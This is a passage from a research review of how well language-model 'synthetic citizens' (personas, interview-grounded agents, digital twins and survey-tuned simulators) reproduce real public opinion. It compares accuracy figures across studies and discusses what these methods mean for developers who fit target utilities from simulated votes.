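A language model can also invent details the survey left out, such as a person's political party and hobbies, or write a backstory, which is a first-person account of a life. *MetaPersona* (2026) credits *Anthology* (Moon and colleagues, 2024) with showing that backstories work better than plain lists of demographics. *Anamnesis* (2026) starts with the stories instead. A language model inferred the demographics for its pool of 34,907 backstories from the text, so matching the pool to a real population depends on those guesses.

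Li and colleagues tested the effect of letting a model write more of the persona. The plainest personas contained only census attributes such as age, sex, race and state, sampled together. The second kind added facts such as income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed lists. The third added open-ended details, including political affiliation, and the fourth was free prose. They generated about a million personas with six open models and simulated their votes in US presidential elections.

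When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona, and with the free-prose personas the Democrats won every state. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. The problem remained when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the error varies between models.

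Part of the explanation may be that the model makes too many citizens Democrats when it fills in their affiliations, which would largely decide the election before they vote. Li and colleagues point instead to tone. The longer descriptions were more positive, full of words such as "proud" and "community", and hardly mentioned hardship. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't separate them. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, found that the answers of simulated Bangladeshis were similarly cheerful, with words that scored 5.99 for happiness, compared with 5.60 for real people's.

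*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a smaller penalty. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas for a demographic group from its own knowledge, then compared them with a prompt that stated one attribute, such as "You are Male". They measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. The written personas did worse on four of five American surveys. On the General Social Survey, for example, the share was 16.0% with written personas and 15.1% with the single attribute. Personas based on each respondent's answers to other questions in that survey did better, but they require a real person's data.

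The Korean test shows why an average can hide the effect of a narrative. On a question about climate technology, 51% of real respondents chose the first position, compared with 76% of synthetic citizens given only demographics and 12% of those given the full narrative. If the synthetic vote shares became training labels, the 76% share would train a student model to prefer that policy and the 12% share would train it to reject it, even though the sample contained the same people and only their descriptions differed.

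### How often researchers check

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas and appeared at leading AI and language-processing venues between 2023 and April 2025. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative, and 27 (43%) targeted a "general population" without specifying which one. Gender was the most frequently mentioned attribute, in 25 studies, while 16 mentioned political views. About half mentioned no sociodemographic attribute in their main text, and a third reused an existing dataset without changes.

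Many of these studies were about personalised chatbots or consistent characters in dialogue, and a few used film characters, so they needed a representative sample less than an assembly does. The review also searched only for the word "persona" and left out social science journals, where sampling gets more attention. But 35% is a generous count, because it includes any study that discussed representativeness, whether or not its personas were representative.

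## Do interviews and survey training make better synthetic citizens?

Researchers have tried two ways to improve on personas made of demographic facts. One builds each synthetic citizen from a long interview or questionnaire a real person completed. The other fine-tunes the simulator on survey results so that it learns how opinions vary within each group. Both make synthetic answers more accurate on questions that resemble the source data. But a target utility has to rank many outcomes that no survey has covered, and there is little reason yet to trust either method on those.

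### Agents built from two-hour interviews

An interview-grounded agent is a synthetic citizen built from an interview with one real person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built such agents for 1,052 US adults. A survey firm recruited the participants to match the adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and party, but missed some targets. In the sample, 2.3% had no high-school degree, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against 27.0%. An assembly of these agents would have the same imbalances unless the developer reweighted its votes.

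Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script from an existing interview study, the American Voices Project. The fixed questions ranged from the participant's life story to their family's experience of arrest, and the interviewer added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also completed a personality questionnaire, took part in five psychology experiments and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

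To run an agent, Park and colleagues put the person's interview transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They first used GPT-4o, in 2024, and have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 survey questions that largely repeated questions from the interview, which left 150.

### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

At the retest, participants gave the same answer as before to 79.5% of the survey questions. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others never had a firm opinion. An agent can't fairly be expected to predict such changes, so researchers often divide its accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68% of them, the agent scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

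That figure is easy to misread because even a useless agent can score well above 0. In this study, giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of answers, for a score of 0.75.

An agent can score above 1. Suppose a person has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it 89% of the time. Asked the same question twice, they will give the same answer about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). An agent that always gave the usual answer would match 89% of their answers and score 1.11. An agent that scores close to 1 may therefore miss some of the person's stable opinions.

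The table shows what Park and colleagues found on the General Social Survey, with each result also divided by 79.5%.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 |
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
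| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Predictions from demographics were only one percentage point better than giving everybody the same answer, while predictions from the interview were ten points better. Combining the interview with the person's other survey answers closed about 65% of the gap between demographics and the person's own consistency.

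The interview seems to help mainly by supplying facts. Park and colleagues report that participants directly answered about one survey question in ten during the interview and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript, and to 68.7% when they replaced it with a bullet-point summary. A developer could probably use much shorter interviews or a questionnaire, since a questionnaire alone did just as well.

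Very long interviews also bring modest gains. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected an average of 11.5 hours of published interviews for each of 1,000 public figures and tested agents on what the person said later. For 100 of these figures, an agent given only the person's name answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and one given 1,000 past questions and answers got 89.3%. The model had already learned a lot about these people in training, so interviews might add more for an ordinary citizen.

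Interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28, so the model apparently can't infer how generous someone will be with money from what they say about their life. The agents' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that earn a player the most money.

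There are two reasons for some caution about the results. The combined prompt, which performed best, was not in the study's preregistration, the plan researchers file before they see their data. Five of the eleven authors also have stakes in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### Digital twins that barely beat demographics

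A digital twin is a synthetic citizen built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. Interview-grounded agents are one kind, but most twins are built from questionnaire answers. The best-known public source of such answers is Twin-2K-500, a dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

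For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies and used GPT-4.1 to put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. With 14 demographic facts instead of the full questionnaire, the model scored 0.746, which was not a statistically significant difference. With no information about the person, it scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

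The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 with demographics only. Twins can improve on this measure without getting any closer to people's actual answers. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, a model that answers 3 for both and a model that answers 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

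### Why both results can hold

The accuracy figures conflict less than they seem to. Twin-2K-500's twins seemed successful in their first test, which reported 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to people's own consistency, but did not include a comparison with demographics. The twins were about as accurate in later studies, but Peng and colleagues added that comparison, which made that accuracy look unimpressive.

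The correlations also measure different things. The first version of the interview study reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared answers across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Suppose most people rate honesty at about 6 out of 7, a carbon tax at 4 and tax evasion at 1. If a simulator gives everyone these ratings, its answers will correlate strongly with almost anyone's, because most people put the three in the same order, but they won't show who likes the carbon tax more than others do.

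Something similar may explain why Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for personality when the model was given only demographics. The average error of those predictions was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if the model had predicted the sample average for everybody.

Interviews still had a nine-point advantage over demographics on a plain count of matching answers. I think the best explanation is how closely the information the model was given about a person related to what it had to predict.

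Both teams also made predictions with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that involves no language model. On the General Social Survey, trees given a person's demographics and other survey answers matched 72.6% of the remaining answers, about the same as the best agents. In the digital-twin study, trees given all 500 answers and trained on 650 other people's responses to the same question reached a correlation below 0.29. The 500 answers are evidently of little use for predicting how someone will react to a new experiment, whatever the method, even though someone's answers to most of a social survey can be used to predict the rest well.

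By this standard the twins did reasonably well. Their correlation equalled that of trees trained on about 180 people, even though the twins had seen nobody's responses to the new questions. Newer models probably don't explain much of the difference between the studies. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best average correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a different setting.

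Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model wrote personas from records of people's behaviour. Personas based on film reviews, shopping histories or another survey rarely predicted answers better than a single demographic fact did. Personas based on part of the target survey predicted the rest of it better as the model was given more answers. However, Lee and colleagues attribute much of the failure to personas that the model assigned to the wrong demographic group, so the difference in topic may not fully explain it.

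A developer who only wants vote shares doesn't need every agent to match its person if the errors cancel out, but they don't cancel completely. In the digital-twin study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from a survey of about ten people. On the General Social Survey, the same gap was 0.31 when agents were given demographics and 0.16 when they were given the interview and survey answers. That improvement required real people's answers to many similar questions.

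### Training a simulator on survey results

A developer can also train a model to predict survey percentages directly, without simulating individual citizens. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for this called SubPOP. It contains 3,362 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates.

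During training, the model receives a question and the name of a group, and assigns a probability to the letter of each possible answer. The training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares and these probabilities:

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group that gave answer i, and qᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose 60% of Southerners say yes and 40% say no. A model that predicts 60–40 has a divergence of 0, one that predicts 50–50 has 0.02, and one that predicts 90–10 has 0.31. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that real people give approaches zero, which penalizes a model for putting all its probability on the most popular answer.

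When a question has two possible answers, this objective is the same as the utility loss that Mazeika and colleagues used, apart from a constant that training cannot change. Here, though, the shares come from real people instead of simulated votes. The resulting model can predict shares for questions that nobody has asked, and a developer could use those predictions as labels.

Suh and colleagues measured error as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the answer scale. Predicting "very likely" when most people said "somewhat likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely". Comparing random samples of the same respondents gives an error of 0.031, which is about as low as any method could go. Predicting equal shares for all answers gives 0.178.

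Training reduced the error of the largest model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.138 to 0.094 on survey topics that were not in the training data. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, its error fell from 0.160 to 0.096. The abstract reports reductions of up to 46%, but the detailed results for the four models show reductions of 32% to 40% on the new topics. After training, Llama-3-70B's error was still about three times the minimum.

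### Unseen groups, countries and questions

Survey training carries over well to new groups. For groups in the training data, it closed on average 46.7% of the gap between the smallest model's original error and the minimum, compared with 43.1% for groups left out of training. For example, SubPOP has no separate results for age groups, but the error for people aged 18 to 29 still fell from 0.185 to 0.096.

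Answers to new questions are harder to predict, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed with the World Values Survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained models on the answers of 46 countries and held back several sets of countries and questions. They also repeated each test with a randomly chosen country in the prompt, to see how much the predictions depended on the country. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a scale where 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical.

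| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Training raised the score by 0.192 on new questions in familiar countries, and 0.171 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had therefore mostly learned what survey answers look like in general, such as how widely they usually spread across the options. This is useful, but not enough for a developer who wants the preferences of a particular public.

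Part of the gain may also come just from undoing earlier training. The base version of the same model already scored 0.749 on new questions in familiar countries, and survey training raised this only to 0.770. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that base models predict what people say in conversation better than instruction-tuned ones. Training a model to be a consistent assistant seems to make it worse at imitating a varied public.

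Cao and colleagues then tested their models on a separate Pew Research Center survey. In one set of ten countries, the trained Llama model correctly identified the most popular answer 56.2% of the time, up from 47.2% before training. They advise caution about using any current language model for this purpose.

More recent attempts have improved accuracy most when the training data included the questions being predicted. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, it matched 75.2% of a new person's answers, up from 69.0% before fine-tuning. Given only demographics, a model trained the same way matched 62.2%, so survey training doesn't replace detailed knowledge of the individual. In the economic games, the fine-tuned models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

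Training on people's answers to other questions has helped less. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500, but the fine-tuned model did no better overall on the new studies than the ordinary version. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, did worse. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues left the model unchanged and used real answers to adjust its predictions.

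### Would either method work for unusual outcomes?

A target utility has to determine choices such as whether to save an OpenAI model's weights or a terminally ill child. Nobody seems to have tested interviews or survey training on choices like this, and the existing results suggest different problems with each method.

A two-hour life story probably contains very little about what should happen to AI systems. Without relevant facts, the agent has to rely on demographics and the simulator's tendencies. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were on average closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. If this also holds for questions about the fate of AI systems, a thousand agents would largely repeat the simulator's default answers.

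That opinion may well be too favourable to technology. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of their human counterparts, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. Their answers also distinguished between people better than usual on technology questions, but this wouldn't correct the bias, because a vote share depends on the average answer.

With trade-offs between lives, I worry more that agents are too rational. The twins tended to choose the answer that is correct by textbook standards, and they failed to reproduce some common inconsistencies in human choices. They did show one of these, the tendency to stay with a default option, in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the famous experiment was in the model's training data. Agents might similarly produce neat, consistent exchange rates between lives that real people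 would not endorse.

A developer could remedy this by changing the interview to ask participants about AI and about whose lives to save first, and by having each of them judge a hundred or so pairs of outcomes. The agents would then extrapolate from relevant answers, as they did successfully on the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, or about $63,000 in total, roughly the price of a citizens' jury. Their participants consented only to academic use, so a company would need new interviews. Giving an interview also does not authorise an agent to vote on the participant's behalf.

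A different weakness of survey training is that the "unseen" questions in its tests came from the same sort of opinion surveys as the training data. A choice between a kayak and a fall in global poverty is much less like that data. Adding more survey data of the same kind may not help much, even on ordinary questions. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as many examples would bring one model's error down to 0.07, still more than double the minimum.

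The format of the questions matters too. Survey answers usually come in a fixed order, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a model can learn that people tend to prefer certain positions in the list. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answers, the score for familiar questions in new African countries fell from 0.881 to 0.820. The order is arbitrary in a choice between two outcomes, so a developer would again need to swap the options.

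A direct test of either method would be fairly cheap. The developer could collect real votes on a few hundred pairs of outcomes, train the simulator on some of the pairs, and score its predictions on the rest. The test pairs should contain only outcomes that never appear in training, unlike those in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues.

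## How closely do synthetic publics match real ones?

Most synthetic publics consist of an ordinary language model prompted with short personas, without interview data or survey training. In recent tests, their average answer to a question was typically 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations away from the real average. They are worse at reproducing how real people combine their answers, and worse still at predicting any one person's answers. A developer who collects vote shares mainly needs the averages, but an error of half a standard deviation can turn 40% support for a policy into about 64%.

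### Early tests, one question at a time

Argyle and colleagues based their claim of algorithmic fidelity partly on GPT-3's predictions of how individual Americans had voted. But *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* notes that the personas in silicon samples of American voters, including those in Argyle's study, usually include party and ideology, which makes votes much easier to predict.

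Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models with the public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The models' answers differed systematically from those of real demographic groups, and the answers of some models trained on human feedback leaned left. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers changed with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the model.

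They also found variance compression, meaning that synthetic citizens differ from one another less than real people do. On a rating scale, this can leave the average intact. If three people answer 2, 4 and 6 and their synthetic counterparts all answer 4, both averages are 4. A yes-or-no vote has no middle option. When a share p of the public says yes, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), so a synthetic public with too little variance must also have the wrong vote share. If 60% of people say yes and every synthetic citizen gives the most common answer, the synthetic share is 100%.

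According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) used the term "machine bias" for low variance combined with large errors whose direction changes unpredictably from topic to topic. The unpredictability matters more to a developer than the size of the errors. If a simulator were always ten points too far left, the developer could shift every result ten points to the right. That correction would fail if the simulator were ten points too favourable to a carbon tax and ten points too hostile to immigration.

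*SimBench* (2025) compared 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and found that even the best had limited ability to simulate groups of people. Each tenfold increase in model size raised scores by roughly the same amount, so larger models should do better. But the study also found a trade-off between standard alignment training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions.

Some tests of older models went well. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) showed that GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 nationally representative American survey experiments (cited in Wang, 2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*). Maier and colleagues (2025), who worked with Colgate-Palmolive, simulated 57 surveys about new personal-care products. They had the model write free-text replies and converted each reply to a rating by comparing it with reference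 statements. The simulated ranking of products reached about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they take the same survey twice.

Unlike ordinary polls, experiments and rankings depend on differences, so an error that affects both sides equally cancels out. A simulator that overrates every toothpaste by the same amount can still rank them correctly. A target utility is also a ranking, so these results are encouraging for simulated assemblies. But its outcomes vary far more than toothpastes do, and if machine bias varies by topic, the errors on two very different outcomes won't cancel.

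### Newer models and other countries

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tested a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 on Singapore. Each persona contained 14 demographic facts about one of 2,012 World Values Survey participants. The model answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times as each persona. Its averages were off by 0.40 standard deviations, but the error varied widely between questions.

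| Question | Scale | Real average | Synthetic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fills important jobs | 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree) | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Immigration gives asylum to the persecuted | 0 to 2 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Divorce | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 4.14 | 6.02 |
| Benefits fraud | 1 to 10 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| Euthanasia | 1 to 10 | 4.06 | 4.34 |

An average of 2.00 on the first question means that practically every synthetic citizen agreed. Practically all of them also gave the strictest possible answer on benefits fraud, theft, bribery and terrorism. Real Singaporeans' answers varied more on all of these questions. Putting the whole questionnaire into one prompt, which the study calls fast sampling, cut the cost from about $604 to $302 and slightly reduced the error, to 0.37.

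Errors in Europe were about as large, at least with two models from 2025. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports on 14,000 synthetic citizens, each built from one respondent to the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Across 15 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.44 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini by 0.50. Both models overstated Europeans' worry about climate change, support for redistribution and confidence in their own ability to take part in politics. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average was 0.56 too low and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 too high, so the result on such a question could depend on which model is used.

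The least engaged citizens almost disappeared. About 20% of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of the synthetic ones. (Real assemblies, which rely on volunteers, probably have a milder version of this problem.)

Wang tested two open models on 42 questions and 30 countries from the same European survey to find out where a simulator's differences between countries come from. The median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the persona left out the country's name and 0.52 when it included the name. The demographic facts therefore did almost nothing to distinguish countries, and the models relied on what they associate with each country's name. Those associations were moderately accurate, which makes them useful for rough comparisons of national averages, but they didn't help predict individuals' answers.

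American tests published in 2026 are also mostly unfavourable. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large congressional election survey. Accuracy varied substantially between models, and the results were highly sensitive to prompt wording. The polling firm Verasight compared models with 2,000 US adults in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* and reported poor replication on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

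With errors of this size, a synthetic public can help a developer test the wording of questions and can identify those on which opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people prefer one outcome, an estimate that is half a standard deviation too low still shows 75% preferring it. On close questions, an error that large can easily produce the wrong majority.

### Describing opinion instead of sampling it

Silicon sampling treats each answer as a random draw from the people who fit the persona. If 70% of bus drivers in Ohio support a carbon tax, a model playing one of them should say yes about 70% of the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that a model usually gives the same answer every time.

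The first tests did not involve opinions. GPT-4o was told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When the probabilities were swapped, it switched to B. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

The usual remedy for repetitive answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. A model gives each possible answer a score, and the odds between its first and second choices are

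e^(gap / temperature)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. On some tasks the gap was over 14. At a temperature of 1, that makes the first choice more than a million times as likely as the second. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

Jang and colleagues then put 100 Pew questions to GPT-4o under 100 personas. Each question had five possible answers. They measured the error as total variation distance,

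½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of real people who gave answer i and qᵢ is the share of synthetic citizens who did. This equals the share of synthetic answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. For the personas it was 0.46. When Jang and colleagues skipped the personas and simply asked the model what percentage of the public would give each answer, the error fell to 0.22.

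The error was 0.48 even when the personas copied the demographics of the people who had answered each question, so unsuitable personas don't explain the difference. The model's descriptions also had a lower error than the personas on the 25 questions that it described worst (0.34 compared with 0.49), so their advantage wasn't limited to questions where the model was well informed.

Jang and colleagues asked the model some questions 50 times under the same persona, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. A real bus driver, for example, would usually repeat his answer too. But a bus driver persona stands for every driver who fits it, and in those cases the model gives all of them the same opinion.

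The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to be largely responsible. On artificial sampling tasks, the average error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.34 in the instruction-tuned version. For a Mistral model it rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and for a Qwen model from 0.20 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training, each stage increased the error. Extra training on code didn't have this effect, so the cause is something about instruction tuning rather than additional training in general. This fits the trade-off in *SimBench* and means that a developer's best chat model may be a poor simulator.

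Developers may not need synthetic citizens to collect vote shares. Asking a model once what share of Americans would prefer the carbon tax could replace 100 persona calls and give a more accurate answer. Jang and colleagues found that describing had a smaller but consistent advantage on 24 questions with two to four possible answers, which are closer to a choice between two outcomes. On three open models, the error was 0.18 to 0.20 for describing and 0.25 to 0.36 for personas.

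But Pew publishes its results, so a model may have partly memorized them, which it can't have done for most pairs on a developer's list. Jang and colleagues warn that a description's accuracy can't be verified in advance for a population without survey data. A description also contains no individual citizens, so it can't be used for an assembly whose members are supposed to talk to each other.

For those cases, the proposed remedy is to vary the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces and punctuation didn't help. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and small open models, all older than the simulators a developer would use now. The random-number test gave similar results for five other families of models, though the number chosen most often differed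 between families.

### Whole respondents

A synthetic public can match the real one's percentages on every survey question and still combine opinions in the wrong way. Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax, half supports stricter gun laws, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then a quarter of people support both, a quarter support neither, and half support only one. If a simulator makes everyone a loyal partisan, half its citizens support both policies and half support neither. Each question still splits 50–50, but the simulation leaves out the half of the public that supports only one policy.

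*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* introduced the respondent coverage gap in October 2026 to measure this kind of failure. Each person's answers to 100 questions form a single point, and the distance between two people is their average disagreement over the questions both answered. For rating scales, disagreement is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For questions with unordered answers, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

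For every real person, the researcher finds the nearest synthetic citizen and records the distance. Some real people will have a close match and others won't. The measure uses the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hard to match without depending on the single oddest one. It then divides by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

RCG = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H)

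H is the set of human respondents and G is the set of generated ones. A second sample of real people should score about 1, and in the study it did. A score of 1.3 means that, at the 95th percentile, the distance to the nearest synthetic citizen is 30% greater than the distance to the nearest other person.

The study used the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. It compared real and synthetic people within hundreds of groups, such as women in their thirties. Four of the six models date from 2026. An older one, Llama-3.3-70B, played the citizens in the simulated assembly.

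The table also includes two statistical methods that work without a language model. One draws each answer independently from the real percentages for that group. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related. The "corrected" columns show the models' scores after the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the real percentages.

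| Source of respondents | Values survey | Values survey, corrected | Election survey | Election survey, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
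| Independent draws | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer independently from the real percentages, even though independent draws produce people whose opinions are unrelated to one another. Part of the reason is that the models give their most common answers too often, which leaves a person with many unusual opinions without a close match, whereas independent draws produce unusual answers as often as they should. Once the researchers corrected the models' percentages, every model did better than independent draws.

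However, the improvement was small, and the models still did much worse than the copula. They evidently capture some of how opinions go together, but less than a table of pairwise correlations would.

The models also failed in different ways. The researchers detected this by reversing the measure and finding the nearest real person to each synthetic citizen. Llama's citizens scored 0.72 on the values survey, so they were closer to real people than real people are to each other. They clustered around typical sets of opinions and did not represent less typical people. On the election survey, gpt-5.4-nano, Qwen and gpt-oss scored between 1.14 and 1.21, so some of their citizens held combinations of opinions unlike any real person's.

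The statistical methods had access to the real answers and the models didn't, which could make the comparison unfair. But the results barely changed when the researchers fitted those methods to one set of people and tested them on another, though Llama then tied with independent draws on the election survey. A developer with no survey couldn't use either statistical method, so they are better treated as benchmarks for the models than as alternatives to them.

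Showing the model all of a citizen's earlier answers, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap between synthetic and real publics in all 12 tests, and in two of them the model clearly beat independent draws. The full GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than independent draws on the election survey. Nothing the researchers tried beat the copula. Generating more synthetic citizens improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 for every 100 real people, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the values survey, and the trend suggests that reaching 1 would take at least half a million.

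This matters when a developer puts many questions to the same simulated citizens in order to fit a utility to each one, look for coalitions or have them debate. Those uses require a realistic mix of people, which current synthetic publics can't be relied on to provide. A developer who draws a fresh panel for each question and keeps only the percentages, as Mazeika and colleagues did, is unaffected.

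### Individuals

*Answering the persona, not the person*, a study of 14,000 Europeans, compared each synthetic citizen with the person it came from. It gave the models 31 facts about each person, including country, age and education. Twenty-one were statements about values, such as how important it is to follow traditions. The researchers then used regression to predict the real people's answers from the same 31 facts, and did the same for each model's answers.

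To put the results on one scale, they calculated

explained variance = R² × Var(synthetic answers) / Var(human answers)

R² is the share of variance in the answers that the facts predict. The table shows averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of human answers set to 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
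| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The persona explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The paper calls this over-determination. Two real people with the same 31 facts often disagree because their answers also depend on their experiences, mood and error. The models' answers largely lack this variation. When GPT-5-mini was asked the same question again under the same persona, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the facts couldn't explain.

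The persona explained about 70% of the variance in each model's answers, but only 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. Some of the human variation is noise that nobody would want in a target, but noise can't account for the whole difference. Even if it made up half the variance in people's answers, the persona would explain only 38% of the rest (0.192 / 0.5).

A persona can determine a model's answers too strongly even when those answers vary at least as much as people's. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the persona explained 23% of the variance in people's answers, but the variance it explained in Gemini's answers was 1.22 times the total variance in people's.

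GPT-5-mini relied on whichever fact in the persona sounded most like the question. On support for reducing income differences, one statement about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the persona explained in its answers. In people, the same statement accounted for 14%, and country mattered more than the statement did. The design may have encouraged this, because every prompt listed the values immediately before the question. The prompts also told the model to play "a consumer", which is an odd role for questions about religion and loyalty. Even so, a developer who adds a relevant attitude to a persona should expect the model to give it too much weight.

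The number of effective dimensions measures how many independent patterns the answers contain. The study used the participation ratio, which has the standard formula

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

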